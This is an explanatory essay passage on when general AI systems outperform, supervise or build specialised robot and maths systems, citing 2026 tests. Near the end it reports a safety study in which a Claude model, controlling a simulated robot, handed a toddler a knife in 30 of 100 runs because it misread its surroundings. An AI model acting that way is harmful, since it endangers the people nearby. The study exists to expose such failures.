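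General systems tend to overtake specialised ones when a task depends on abilities that many other tasks also use, and when each new model improves those abilities faster than a small team can improve its specialised system. This happened in mathematics in about a year. It may now be happening in robot control, though a general system that needs half an hour for a task is not competitive with a dedicated controller on most factory floors.

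### General systems that use and make specialists

The two kinds of system can also work together. Anthropic found in July 2026 that language models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints themselves, but could do real navigation and manipulation when they supervised a pretrained controller. Similarly, in the Mercedes robot, one Gemini model kept track of the whole job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms.

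A specialised tool can also hold a general system back. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports tests at Toloka in which GPT-6 Astra controlled two robot arms. When the model could only choose from a list of ready-made movements, it succeeded 25% of the time on a simple test. When it used the cameras to guide the arms itself, it succeeded 90% of the time on a harder one, at about $5 an attempt. A conventional control program succeeded 30% of the time. These were small tests by a company that sells data to AI developers, but they suggest that a general system needs tools with fine enough control to let it use some judgment.

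General systems increasingly make the tools too. In the test by Artificial Analysis, a model wrote code during practice that was in effect a small specialised program, then used it in rooms it had never seen. Gasgoo reports that Google's general model Gemini 4 Argon helped develop the company's robot models by generating simulated training data and analysing failed attempts. Even AlphaProof depended on a general language model to translate a huge number of practice problems into Lean.

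Advocates of specialisation may well be right that one AI shouldn't fold both proteins and laundry, but one AI could still build the separate systems that do. Goldfeder and colleagues come close to this idea when they recommend combining specialists into larger systems, and Drexler's service for developing services is nearly the same. The idea also applies to machines modelled on the brain, since a brain emulation could write a program that plays chess better than it does. The same goes for harder tasks. People built AlphaFold, although none of them can work out the shape of a large protein in their head.

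However, it is hard to combine general judgment with specialised action. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then through a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in the written versions, but when they controlled the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rate in a real kitchen should be lower. But a model that knows not to hand a child a knife can still do it if it doesn't recognise what the robot is holding.
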